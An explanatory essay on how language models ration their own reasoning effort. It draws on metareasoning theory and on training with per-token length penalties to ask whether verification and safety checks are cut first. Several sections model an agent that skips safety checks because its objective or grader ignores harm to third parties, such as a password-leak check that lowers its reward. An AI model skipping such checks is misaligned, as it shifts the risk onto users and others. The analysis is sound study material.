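# When Models Choose Their Own Reasoning Effort, Is Verification the First Casualty?

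## What does it mean for a model to choose its own reasoning effort?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Earlier chat models began their answers immediately, whereas a reasoning model first outputs an intermediate trace that works through the task step by step. Raschka (2026), who gives this definition in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, cautions against taking "reasoning" as a claim that the model reasons the way people do. OpenAI's o1 popularized the idea in 2024. DeepSeek followed about four months later with its R1 model and a published training recipe, and by July 2026 Raschka described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases.

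The pieces of text in the trace are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI says a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Developers who use its models do not see these tokens but pay for them at the output rate. In an example from *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the same feature in its Claude models, a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 yields three lines of long division as "thinking", and then the answer, 21. Anthropic says that on harder problems Claude uses this space to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. Part of a model's checking therefore happens inside the reasoning, and a model that skips the reasoning loses the usual place to do that checking.

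Reasoning tokens are one form of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Another form is the extra steps taken by an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools, reading files, running commands and looking at the results. Every request uses more of this computation, which is why people limit it. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level they tried. The average cost of a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high.

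### Who does the rationing

Three parties have a say in how much a model thinks, and Anthropic's products show all of them at work.

The user can pick an effort level, from low to max. Developers send it with each request, and chat app users choose it from a menu next to the send button. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* notes that an administrator at a business customer can remove levels from that menu or set the default for new chats.

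When a developer doesn't set an effort level, the company's default applies. Anthropic's *Effort* lists the default as high for most Claude models and medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A developer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level therefore dropped from high to medium. Defaults can also rise. In *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, Anthropic said it would automatically move existing users of its coding agent up to extra high if they had never set a level.

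The model then decides whether and how long to reason within whatever effort level applies, which is called self-allocation. "Decides" here means only that the output either opens with reasoning or doesn't, and that the reasoning runs longer or shorter. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude evaluates how complex each request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer. A simple factual question may get a direct reply with no thinking, and a single conversation can mix turns with and without it. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, built about the cleanest version possible, a small model whose first token selects one of three modes (no thinking, short or long) with no separate program to route the question. *When2Think* (2026) splits the choice into two linked decisions, both shaped by training: whether to start reasoning, and how much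 computation to spend after starting.

Anthropic describes thinking as "always on" for several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. This means that the user cannot switch thinking off, though the model can still skip it.

### What the levels do

Anthropic describes the thinking at each level roughly as follows, and Anthropic adds the kind of work it has in mind.

| Level | Thinking | Suggested use |
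|---|---|---|
| low | As little as possible; none on simple tasks | Simple jobs where speed and cost matter most |
| medium | Moderate; may skip simple queries | Agent work that balances speed, cost and quality |
| high | On most requests that benefit; deep on complex tasks | Difficult reasoning and code |
| xhigh | More readily and deeper than at high | Coding and agent runs of over 30 minutes |
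| max | Most readily and deepest, with no constraint on length | Problems that need the most thorough analysis |

The effort setting affects every token in the response, not just the thinking, so at lower levels Claude also tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call, and act without first explaining a plan.

No effort level guarantees that Claude will think on every request. In an earlier version of the same table, Anthropic wrote that Claude "always" thought at max and extra high, and "almost always" at high, but the current version withdraws this. Anthropic calls effort soft guidance, meaning that it influences behavior without fixing a number of tokens. Even at low, Claude still thinks about problems that are hard enough, but less than it would at a higher level.

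The output limit is a separate control that a developer uses to set the maximum number of tokens for thinking and answer combined. When generation reaches the limit, it stops, leaving a visibly cut-off answer and a status code that gives the reason. Too little effort is harder to detect because the answer looks finished and may not show how much work went into it.

Agents add a complication because the model chooses again after every tool call. Claude can think between calls, evaluating each result before the next step. But Anthropic reports that the first request after new user input typically carries most of the reasoning, that follow-up requests which only process tool results can skip thinking even at max effort, and that thinking per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. This may be the most important paragraph in the documentation for the question of verification, because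 an agent would notice a failed command or unexpected file contents right after receiving a tool result.

The wording of a prompt can also move the threshold. Adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages thinking on that turn, and "Answer directly without deliberating." discourages it, though the second phrase does not work reliably on Haiku 5.5. A developer can put similar guidance in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, which shifts the threshold for every request. Anthropic suggests trying the effort level first and measuring the effect of any such phrase before relying on it. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* lists "double-check your work" among "verification rituals", instructions that its strongest models often take literally and that can waste tokens.

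The other two large American developers, OpenAI and Google, offer much the same arrangement under other names, in which a person sets a general tendency and the model decides how much to reason in each case. OpenAI offers levels from none to max, with the range and default depending on the model, and its models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks within a level. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, do not accept "none". Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "dynamic thinking" as the default, which developers can steer with a thinking level. That level is medium by default on Gemini 3.8 Flash and high on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lowest level, minimal, exists only on some models, and Google has warned that it does not guarantee that thinking is off. Both companies also have a hard limit on output that counts the reasoning.

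### Verification, safety checks and hedging

Three kinds of careful behavior might suffer when a model thinks less, and they are easy to run together.

Verification is any step taken to find out whether a result, an assumption or an action is right. For example, a model asked to scale a pancake recipe from four people to ten might calculate the new amount of flour, then check that the amount per person hasn't changed. A coding agent might run a test, or read a file before editing it to confirm that the function it plans to change is there.

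In a safety check, a model considers whether a request or action could cause harm or go beyond what the user authorized. For example, before an assistant tidying up an inbox permanently deletes four hundred old messages, it considers whether the user's request covered that.

Hedging is telling the user that an answer is uncertain, incomplete or unchecked. For example, a model asked whether a pharmacy is open on a public holiday might give the usual hours and add that it has not confirmed them for the holiday.

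The amounts of verification and hedging need not change together. Verification can take many tokens, while a hedge adds about a dozen to the answer. A model could in principle skip a check and include a note that it did so, which would be much better than omitting both the check and the note.

### A claim that an experiment could refute

A model that works less will almost by definition check less, because it does less of everything. In a tutorial, Anthropic tells customers that lower effort means "briefer thinking and fewer checks", along with less planning and less exploration of options. Anthropic also cautions that in long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check. All of this would be true even if lower effort reduced every activity by the same proportion.

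For verification to be the "first casualty", something stronger has to be true: for the same cut in effort, checking falls by a larger proportion than planning, exploring or executing. For each activity, the quantity to compare is

drop = 1 − (amount at lower effort ÷ amount at higher effort).

If an agent goes from 20 searches, 10 edits and 10 checks to 10, 5 and 5, each falls by 50%, so none was cut more than the others. If it instead ends with 10 searches, 5 edits and 2 checks, checking falls by 80%, and the claim that verification is the first casualty holds for that agent.

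In real logs, whether verification is cut most depends heavily on what counts as a check. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) sorted the actions of coding agents into types and compared Claude Opus 4.8 at low and extra-high effort on the same 110 tasks. Total actions per run were 42% lower at low effort, at 31.3 compared with 54.4. Multiplying those totals by the share of each type gives a rough count by activity. File edits fell by about a quarter and file reads by nearly half. Workspace inspection, where the agent looks over its own changes, fell by roughly four fifths, from a little over one action per run to about one every five runs. By that measure, verification was cut most by a wide margin, but the category is tiny and covers only one kind of checking. Test runs are a separate type, and file reads may or may not be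 checks, since an agent may open a file to learn what is in it or to confirm what it already assumed, and the two look the same in the log. The sorting is also imperfect. It was done by a rule-based program, which disagreed with a panel of six language models on the basic type of action in about 18% of the sampled cases where the panel itself had a clear view.

Sun and colleagues sorted the steps of agent runs into ten groups of behavior and found that evaluation, the group that includes checking, had the largest change in share, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest levels. A large group can gain the most points and still grow by a smaller proportion than a small one, so the result suggests the claim is right but doesn't establish it. The setting is also an unreliable measure of effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning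 set to none and 5.4 at low, and cost more than four times as much without reasoning. An experimenter has to say whether a "cut in effort" means a lower setting, fewer reasoning tokens or less work overall.

### Why turning the dial is not enough

Both studies set the effort level externally and observed what changed. This method can show what a user or a company gives up by choosing a lower level, but not what a model drops when it chooses the level itself.

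One problem is that the effort level is itself a signal to the model. Anthropic inserts the effort value into Claude's prompt and says that a low value directs the model toward fewer checks. If checking then collapses, the experimenter may have measured how well the model follows that signal. A model that skips thinking at high effort has received no signal to check less, and has treated this particular request as not needing the work.

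Comparing turns on which the model thought with turns on which it didn't, without changing the effort level, is also misleading because the model chose which requests to think about. In the experiment by Kassenaar and colleagues, answers in the two brief modes were more accurate than answers in the long mode, but the model had used the brief modes for the easier problems, so the result isn't evidence that short reasoning improves mathematics. Similarly, a turn without thinking may contain few checks because there was little to check.

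The narrower question that matters is how much more the model would have checked if it had thought, on the requests where it chose to skip thinking and nobody changed the effort level. One way to estimate this is to run an identical request many times at one level and compare the runs that opened with thinking against those that did not. Because the prompt is the same, only chance separates the two groups at the start. This method works only for requests near the threshold, where the model sometimes thinks and sometimes doesn't. If the model skips thinking every time, there is nothing to compare, and forcing it to think with a firmer prompt or a higher level reintroduces the outside signal.

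All of these designs are limited by how much of a model's reasoning researchers can see. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning and OpenAI hides the raw text, so an outside researcher can count the tests an agent ran but not the calculations it redid in its reasoning. Badertdinov and Golubev did not look at reasoning at all, so in their data, a model that moved its checking from its actions to its reasoning would look like one that had stopped checking.

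## When is a check worth its cost, according to metareasoning theory?

The number of checks a model drops at lower effort doesn't show whether it should have kept them. A second look is mostly wasted on an easy sum but may be very valuable before running a command that wipes a disk. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, researchers in statistics and artificial intelligence developed a theory of this difference, which they called metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop.

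### The value of computation

In classical decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory ignores the work of finding that action. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good objected to this in 1952, using "type I" for rationality that ignores the cost of inference and "type II" for rationality that includes it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes his later definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1968 Good proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues,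 2012) reports that James Matheson reached the same idea that year from the theory of what information is worth to a decision maker.

Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, applied the idea to medicine, where the harm from thinking longer is easy to see. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a computer that monitors a patient with breathing trouble and must decide on a costly treatment. Computing longer makes its estimate of the patient's condition more precise but also makes the patient wait. Horvitz split the value of the computation into an object-related part (better information about the patient) and an inference-related part (here, the harm of delay). The total rises to a peak and then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak even though more time would still improve the estimate. If the patient suddenly gets worse,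 a crude method that gives decent results quickly can become more useful than a better one that takes longer.

Two years later, Horvitz and colleagues called the net gain the "expected value of computation" and proposed that a system stop and act when no further amount of computing has a positive expected value. Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who may be in respiratory failure. A ventilator could save her if she is, but if she isn't, it exposes her to a long hospital stay and the risk of pneumonia. The decision depends only on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above or below the point at which the ventilator becomes the better choice. In tests on a network of 37 medical variables, the range in which a typical probability could lie halved about every 36 seconds. The computer could often determine whether the probability was above or below that point well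 before it had a final figure.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to single steps of thought, and their 1991 article *Principles of Metareasoning* became the standard reference. For any computation,

value of computation = expected utility of the best action after the computation − expected utility of the best action now − cost of the computation.

The result of a computation isn't known beforehand, so the "after" term is an average over the results it might give. The stopping rule then becomes a loop, which *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) uses to play the board game Othello. The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then makes the move that looks best.

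A computation that cannot change the choice of action therefore has no value, however much it reveals. This principle let Russell's program ignore most of the game tree. The program won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep and scored positions the same way, and it examined about 76,000 positions compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. A language model's check is similarly irrelevant if the model would give the same answer whatever the check found.

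A modest increase in the penalty for delay can greatly reduce how long it is rational to think. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked through a case in which the quality of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which rises quickly at first and levels off near 1. If each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from the answer's value, the best time to stop is after 9.16 seconds. Doubling the penalty to 0.08 cuts that by about three quarters, to 2.23 seconds. By the same formula, at a penalty of 0.1 or more, even the first moment of thought loses more value than it adds, so it is rational to answer at once. A model that skips thinking may therefore be behaving sensibly.

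### Pricing a single check

Suppose a model has a draft answer and can either deliver it or check it first. Which is better depends on six quantities. The example values below are invented. L and c are in the same units, such as cents.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the draft is wrong | 0.05 |
| d | Detection rate: share of wrong drafts in which the check finds the error | 0.8 |
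| r | Repair rate: share of detected errors that the model then fixes | 0.9 |
| f | Harmful-flip rate: share of correct drafts that the check turns into wrong answers | 0.01 |
| L | Loss from delivering a wrong answer | 100 or 1 |
| c | Cost of the check | 0.5 |

Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With it, the delivered answer can be wrong because the draft was wrong and the check failed to fix it, which has probability p(1 − dr), or because the draft was right and the check spoiled it, which has probability (1 − p)f. Subtracting the expected loss with the check from the expected loss without it, and then taking off the cost, leaves

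value of the check = L[pdr − (1 − p)f] − c.

With the example values, 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The check finds 40 of those errors, and the model repairs 36. Of the 950 correct drafts, the check makes 9.5 wrong on average. The number of wrong answers falls from 50 to 23.5, so each check prevents 0.0265 errors on average.

At L = 100, the check is worth 2.65, so its net value is 2.15 after subtracting 0.5 for running it. At L = 1, its net value is 0.0265 − 0.5 = −0.4735, so the model should skip it. The error rate and the check are the same in both cases, and only the loss from a mistake differs. The check breaks even at a loss of about 19.

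The harmful-flip term departs from the classical theory. A perfect reasoner can always ignore an unreliable result, so a computation can't make its expected decision worse except by using time or compute. A language model might redo a correct sum, make a mistake and adopt the wrong answer. With the other values unchanged, if the draft is wrong less than about 1.4% of the time, the check introduces more errors than it fixes, so it does harm even if it uses no time or compute.

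The formula also leaves out one benefit. In four of the 1,000 answers, the check finds an error that the model then fails to fix, and the formula counts those four as complete losses. If the model warns the user that something is wrong and the user avoids the loss, the check is worth another 0.4 at L = 100. The actions a check can influence therefore include adding a warning to an answer as well as changing it.

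### Why a rational model would check less

Under the stopping rule, a model should skip any check whose expected benefit is too small to justify the extra reasoning. Checking less is therefore not necessarily a fault, and more checks can cause more mistakes if they lead the model to change correct answers to wrong ones.

Some of the decline in checking should come from models getting better. The check that was worth 2.15 was for a model that gets 5% of such drafts wrong. For a better model that gets 2% wrong, the same check is worth 100 × (0.0144 − 0.0098) − 0.5 = −0.04, so that model is right to skip it. Someone comparing the two models' logs might mistake the missing check for carelessness.

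The theory gives a reason to expect even an agent with no defects to drop verification first. At L = 100, the check adds 2.65 in value at a cost of 0.5, so it stops being worthwhile once the cost of computation rises a little more than fivefold. Suppose the step that produces the draft also costs 0.5, and that without it the answer would certainly be wrong. That step raises the chance of a correct answer from zero to 95%, which is worth 95, so it would remain worthwhile until the cost rose nearly 200 times. The difference arises because a check only improves on an answer that is probably right already, so the error rate limits its value but not the value of producing the draft. The argument is weaker when verification is compared with planning and exploration, which may also be optional on an easy task.

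A model therefore rations its checks well if it keeps those where a mistake is likely or would do serious harm, and drops the rest. A model that skips the check before an irreversible deletion as readily as the one after a simple sum is rationing badly, even if the total number of checks is reasonable. A later section covers measurements of how many of the checks models make are useless.

### How checking gets undervalued

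The formula gives the right decision only if its inputs are right, and an overconfident model underestimates p. Suppose a model estimates that 0.5% of its drafts are wrong when the true figure is 5%. At L = 100, and with the cost of the check set to zero, it calculates the check's value as 100 × (0.0036 − 0.00995) = −0.635. It therefore skips the check, although the true value is 2.65.

Raising the stakes makes this worse. The model's estimates imply that the check spoils more answers than it repairs, so multiplying L by ten makes the estimated harm ten times larger. In this calculation, telling the model that the task is very important would make it even less likely to check. A more accurate estimate of its own error rate would help, and so would a more reliable check. If the harmful-flip rate were 0.001 instead of 0.01, even the overconfident model would run the free check. A separate section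 covers the empirical question of whether models can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

An agent also undervalues checks when a mistake harms people whose losses its objective leaves out. Suppose an error by a coding agent does 100 units of harm. Of these, 10 count in the objective the agent was trained to optimize, perhaps as a failed task, and 90 fall on customers whose records leak. Under the agent's objective, the check is worth 10 × 0.0265 − 0.5 = −0.235, but counting everyone's losses, it is worth 100 × 0.0265 − 0.5 = 2.15. With these numbers, the agent keeps the check only if its objective includes at least 19% of the harm.

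More thinking would not restore the check, because the agent in this case may already estimate its error rate perfectly and reason correctly. Safety checks seem especially likely to be skipped, because they use the user's tokens and time but often protect someone else. In Horvitz's medical example, the computer could account for the losses because an expert physician had specified beforehand how much worse a treatment becomes with each delay. Somebody has to specify the losses for a language model too, or it won't account for them.

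The remaining error comes from judging checks one at a time, when two checks together may be able to change a decision that neither could change alone. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, made their calculations manageable with a "single-step assumption", under which the program values each computation as if it were the last before acting.

Suppose an agent is about to delete an old folder. Deleting it is worth 10 to the user, or −30 if a program still uses the folder and no backup exists. Leaving it alone is worth 0. The two conditions are independent, each with a probability of 0.2, and each one the agent checks subtracts 0.5 from the result.

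- With no checks, the chance that both conditions hold is 0.04, and deleting is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 = 8.4.
- If the agent learns only that a program still uses the folder, deleting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. That still beats leaving it alone, so the finding changes nothing. The same holds if it learns only that there is no backup.
- If it learns that both conditions hold, it leaves the folder alone and avoids a loss of 30.

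Each check costs 0.5 and cannot change the decision on its own, so its value under the single-step rule is −0.5 and the agent deletes the folder without checking. But doing both checks prevents a loss of 30 in 4% of cases, which is worth 1.2 and costs 1. A better plan is to check whether any program uses the folder, then look for a backup only if one does. This plan costs 0.6 on average, for a net gain of 0.6.

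Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the single-step rule favors another computation, the best possible policy does too. But the rule often stops when the best policy would continue, because changing one's mind can take more than one computation. They also showed that stopping is safe when the rule favors stopping both now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The folder example doesn't meet this condition. Once the agent knows that a program uses the folder, looking for a backup is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.5 = 5.5, so even the single-step rule would favor looking, but it stops before the agent learns this.

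Definitions that account for later computations avoid this problem. The stopping rule of Horvitz and colleagues accounts for every possible amount of further computing, so it would count the 0.2 gained from doing both checks. *Learning to Select Computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) defines the value of a computation as what the agent gains by performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. These definitions are harder to compute, which is why Russell and Wefald didn't use one. They called their own short-sighted assumption "untenable in general", but their program still beat a conventional Othello player soundly. How much harm the assumption does depends on the work. It seems likely to do harm in software, where so many failures occur only when two conditions coincide.

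A related problem is that a fixed limit on thinking can stop an agent that still has good reason to continue. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything, divided by the cost of one computation. For the folder, this bound is 1.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4 lookups, and the better plan uses 1.2. The bound applies only to the average, so a single decision can take more. In one of their examples, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and runs simulations to find out which. If the cost of computation is low, the agent should continue until successes lead or trail failures by two. The tally can return to a tie repeatedly, and each time the agent has as much reason to continue as it did at the start. The total cost of a rational agent's computations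 can therefore occasionally exceed what the decision was worth, and a fixed limit would stop the agent in those cases.

### The cost of deciding whether to check

Estimating the value of a check also takes computation. An agent that properly accounted for this would first have to decide whether the estimate was worth making, and before that whether *that* decision was worth making, and so on without end. Horvitz called this "infinite analytical regress" in a 1987 footnote and concluded that designers would have to limit metareasoning by experience or rule of thumb.

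Suppose the 5% error rate in the check example is the average of two equally common kinds of task that look alike at first glance, one with a 9% error rate and the other with 1%. At L = 100, a check is worth 5.07 on the error-prone tasks and −0.77 on the safe ones, so checking every task yields an average of 2.15. A model that could tell the two kinds apart and checked only the error-prone tasks would average 2.535. Sorting the tasks is therefore worth at most 0.385 per task, which is less than the effort of a single check. If sorting takes more than 0.385 per task, the model does better to check everything.

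Horvitz and Breese included the overhead in their equation as a fixed term. In their halting example, working out when to stop takes 0.01 seconds, which is little compared with the 9.16 seconds of work. It is this fast because a short formula gives the answer, but few real problems have such a formula. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They propose judging the agent's program as a whole, by how well it performs on its machine across all the situations it will meet. They call a program "bounded optimal" if no other program would do better on that machine. Such a program need not justify each act of deliberation. It may follow a crude rule, provided that the gains from a better rule would not make up for the time that rule takes to run.

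Under this approach, most of the metareasoning happens before the agent is used. Horvitz and colleagues had already suggested working out control strategies offline when doing so live would cancel the gains. Callaway and colleagues had a program learn to estimate the value of computations from features that take little computation themselves. The program performed close to optimally on problems that included deciding when to stop, and it remained useful in a simulated emergency even when they counted its own overhead against it.

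A language model that chooses its own effort is a learned policy of this kind. The small model that Kassenaar and colleagues trained to pick a mode with its first token uses almost no compute on the choice, so the regress hardly arises while it runs. The difficulty arises in training instead, because a learned policy for when to check reflects the mistakes, their consequences and the effort of checking in its training tasks. There is little reason to trust it on tasks where these differ.

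### The theory applied to language models

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. For a question, its correct answer and a chain of reasoning written by the model,

reward = log(probability of the correct answer with the reasoning) − log(probability of the correct answer without it) − 0.1 × number of reasoning tokens.

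The difference between the logarithms represents the gain in utility, and the last term represents the cost. Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs no separate model to grade the reasoning. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the chains that scored above the average for their question, and ran this cycle five times. The questions covered school science, common sense, grade-school mathematics and logical deduction.

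The experiments compared the method with STaR on two small models from Meta. STaR is an earlier method that trains a model on whichever of its reasoning chains lead to the correct answer, regardless of length. The figures are averages over the four kinds of question, with accuracy rescaled.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
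| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Metareasoning reward | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Metareasoning reward | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

Both models used far fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, and the apparent gains in accuracy are within the margin of error. The evidence that they learned to save reasoning for harder questions, rather than simply to write less, is mixed. On the smaller model, chains for easy questions (those the base model answered correctly without reasoning) were 50% shorter than chains for hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. On the larger model the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%, so the new reward shortened easy and hard chains by about the same proportion. The larger model also scored lower than STaR on a test from outside the training material (36.4% against 40.2%),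 though the margins of error overlap.

Compared with the check formula, the reward discourages verification. If a chain has already brought the probability of the correct answer to 95%, complete certainty would add only about 0.05 to the reward, which is half the penalty for one token, so even a one-token check would lower the total. A check that rescues a badly wrong chain could still be well worth making, since raising the probability from 1% to 90% offsets the penalty for 45 tokens. But the reward penalizes a wrong answer about a drug dose and a wrong answer in a quiz equally, so L is effectively a constant, and the reward leaves out any harm to third parties.

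The method has one advantage over the single-step rule. Because it scores whole chains, it can reward two checks that help only in combination, provided the model happens to write both in one of its four attempts. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test the method on agents, and noted that doing so would require adding a penalty for tool use to the reward. The models they used are small and old by 2026 standards. The next section covers the rewards that developers have used since then.

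Later researchers have questioned whether penalizing token use is enough. Oh and Gobet (2025) argue in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that language models generate and then verify without first assessing how hard the task is or which strategy suits it. They cite a finding that models which start down a poor path seldom recover and lose nearly 20% in accuracy. If so, the repair rate r is low for any check that comes after a bad start, and some of the effort used for checking would do more good at the beginning. They propose adding an explicit monitoring stage before generation, based on psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking, but they ran no experiments. Models that use their first token to choose whether to think already have a minimal version of this stage, though it is unclear how much assessment goes into that choice.

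Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, distinguish two failures that roughly match the ways of undervaluing a check. A model may have the wrong values, such as an objective that omits other people's losses, or it may have the right values and fail to act on them, for example by misjudging its own error rate. They estimated the second failure as the gap between the utility of a model's answers and the utility of the best answers. Every model they tested had this gap, and training on human preferences reduced it but didn't close it. Longer reasoning also narrowed it, with diminishing returns much like the curve Horvitz and Breese assumed in 1990. But the measure doesn't account for the computation used, and on mathematics and programming it sets the rational score at 100%, so a model that followed the stopping rule exactly would still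 count as irrational whenever it got an answer wrong.

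## How are models trained to decide how much to think?

De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a small model for success and subtracted a penalty for each reasoning token. Several developers of large models have since published training methods based on the same idea. The size of the penalty and the definition of success determine which checks increase the model's expected reward.

### Correctness minus a price per token

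Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Raschka explains that in the version DeepSeek used for R1, a program scored each final answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Algebra software can grade mathematics this way, and automatic tests can grade code. The score didn't depend on the reasoning, yet R1 learned to backtrack and correct its mistakes, presumably because attempts that did so reached the right answer more often.

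Nobody had to ask for verification, then. But under this reward checking is also free, so a model has no reason to stop checking an answer that is already right. A length penalty changes that. Its simplest form is

reward = correctness − price × number of reasoning tokens.

Suppose the price is 0.0001 per token (an invented figure) and a model makes two attempts at one problem.

| Attempt | Tokens | Correctness | Reward |
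|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and answers | 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Solves it, rechecks everything, gives the same answer | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of the work below, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, here 0.65. GRPO makes the first attempt more likely because its reward is above the average, and the second less likely because its reward is below it, even though the second answer is correct.

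If the first solution had been wrong, the unchecked attempt would have scored −0.2, while the attempt that found and fixed the mistake would still have scored 0.5. So checking raises the reward only when it leads the model to fix a mistake that the grader can detect. A coding agent might spend 500 tokens confirming that a new function doesn't expose customers' passwords. If the automatic tests cover only whether the function returns the right output, the check lowers the reward by 0.05, even if the agent finds a leak and fixes it.

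With this penalty per token, a 500-token check must raise the chance of satisfying the grader by five percentage points to offset the penalty for its length. The example check in the discussion of metareasoning prevented 0.0265 errors per draft, so it could use at most 265 tokens before the penalty outweighed its benefit, however much damage the error might do.

### One model, several effort levels

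A single price teaches a single habit. To offer a choice of effort levels, developers have to attach different prices to different instructions.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models take their effort level from a line of text in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". *What is reasoning* points out that training alone makes the models respond to that line.

While training its Inkling model, the American AI company Thinking Machines varied the system message and the penalty per token together, so that the model learned to use more or fewer tokens depending on the message. The company's *Thinking effort* gives a continuous range from 0 up to, but not including, 1, with a default of 0.9, and warns that a larger value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which the prompt includes a number from 1 to 100, and the penalty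 per token falls exponentially as the number rises. Training compares attempts only with others at the same level, so a long answer at high effort doesn't lose out to a short one at low effort.

In schemes like these, the effort level changes the penalty for each token but not the penalty for a mistake. If the token penalty is 0.0001 at low effort and 0.00001 at high effort, a 500-token check has to raise accuracy by five percentage points at low effort to offset that penalty, but only by half a point at high effort. A model that had learned this perfectly would drop the checks that seldom find anything when the effort level was lowered, including checks for rare disasters.

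The model can still choose where to use its tokens within an effort level. The training penalty per token is the same for every problem, so reasoning is worth the penalty on hard problems but not on easy ones. A model can therefore learn to allocate its own reasoning without anyone programming it to. This allocation is imperfect. Sun and colleagues found that effort levels act more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget fitted to the task.

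*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained with both a linear length penalty and a hard limit. The effort setting fixes a token budget for each attempt, and an attempt that exhausts its budget is cut off and gets no credit for correctness. A last check before answering therefore increases the length penalty and also risks losing the whole reward if the budget runs out.

DeepSeek trained its earlier V4 models differently. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models for its three modes (no thinking, high and max), each with its own length penalty and its own limit on how much text the model could handle at once. It then distilled more than ten specialists into one model. The combined model generates text, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist, so it presumably picks up each specialist's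 checking habits and typical length. For the max mode, DeepSeek also adds a system prompt instruction to stress-test the logic so that "absolutely no assumption is left unchecked", so some of the extra checking at max is a response to that instruction.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used much the same approach. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning at several effort levels across general, agentic and coding tasks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* counts nine teacher models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three domains, which Moonshot distilled into a single model. Kimi's *Use reasoning effort* lists the levels as low, high and max, with max as the default.

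Alibaba's Qwen3 has a cruder control that interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer from what it has so far. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tried this on the related Qwen3.5-4B. When a response reached the token limit without an answer, they kept the unfinished reasoning, inserted the marker that ends thinking, and added a cue to answer. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 56 percentage points, because the model otherwise ran out of tokens on 96% of attempts. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose by only 9 points. Interruption also removes any check the model would have made later in its reasoning, whether or not that check was needed.

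A model can use fewer tokens without skipping steps by wording the same checks more briefly. Thinking Machines observed that Inkling's reasoning became terser during training, losing grammatical padding but remaining comprehensible, although no part of the reward targeted style. However, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) caution that a shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner. A token count cannot distinguish terser wording from stopping sooner.

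### Learning when to skip thinking

Skipping thinking altogether saves the most tokens but carries the most risk. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small reasoning model skipped its thinking on every question in five mathematics tests, its responses became 81% shorter and its average accuracy fell by almost 13 points. Think-or-skip training aims to get part of that saving by skipping thinking only where it adds little.

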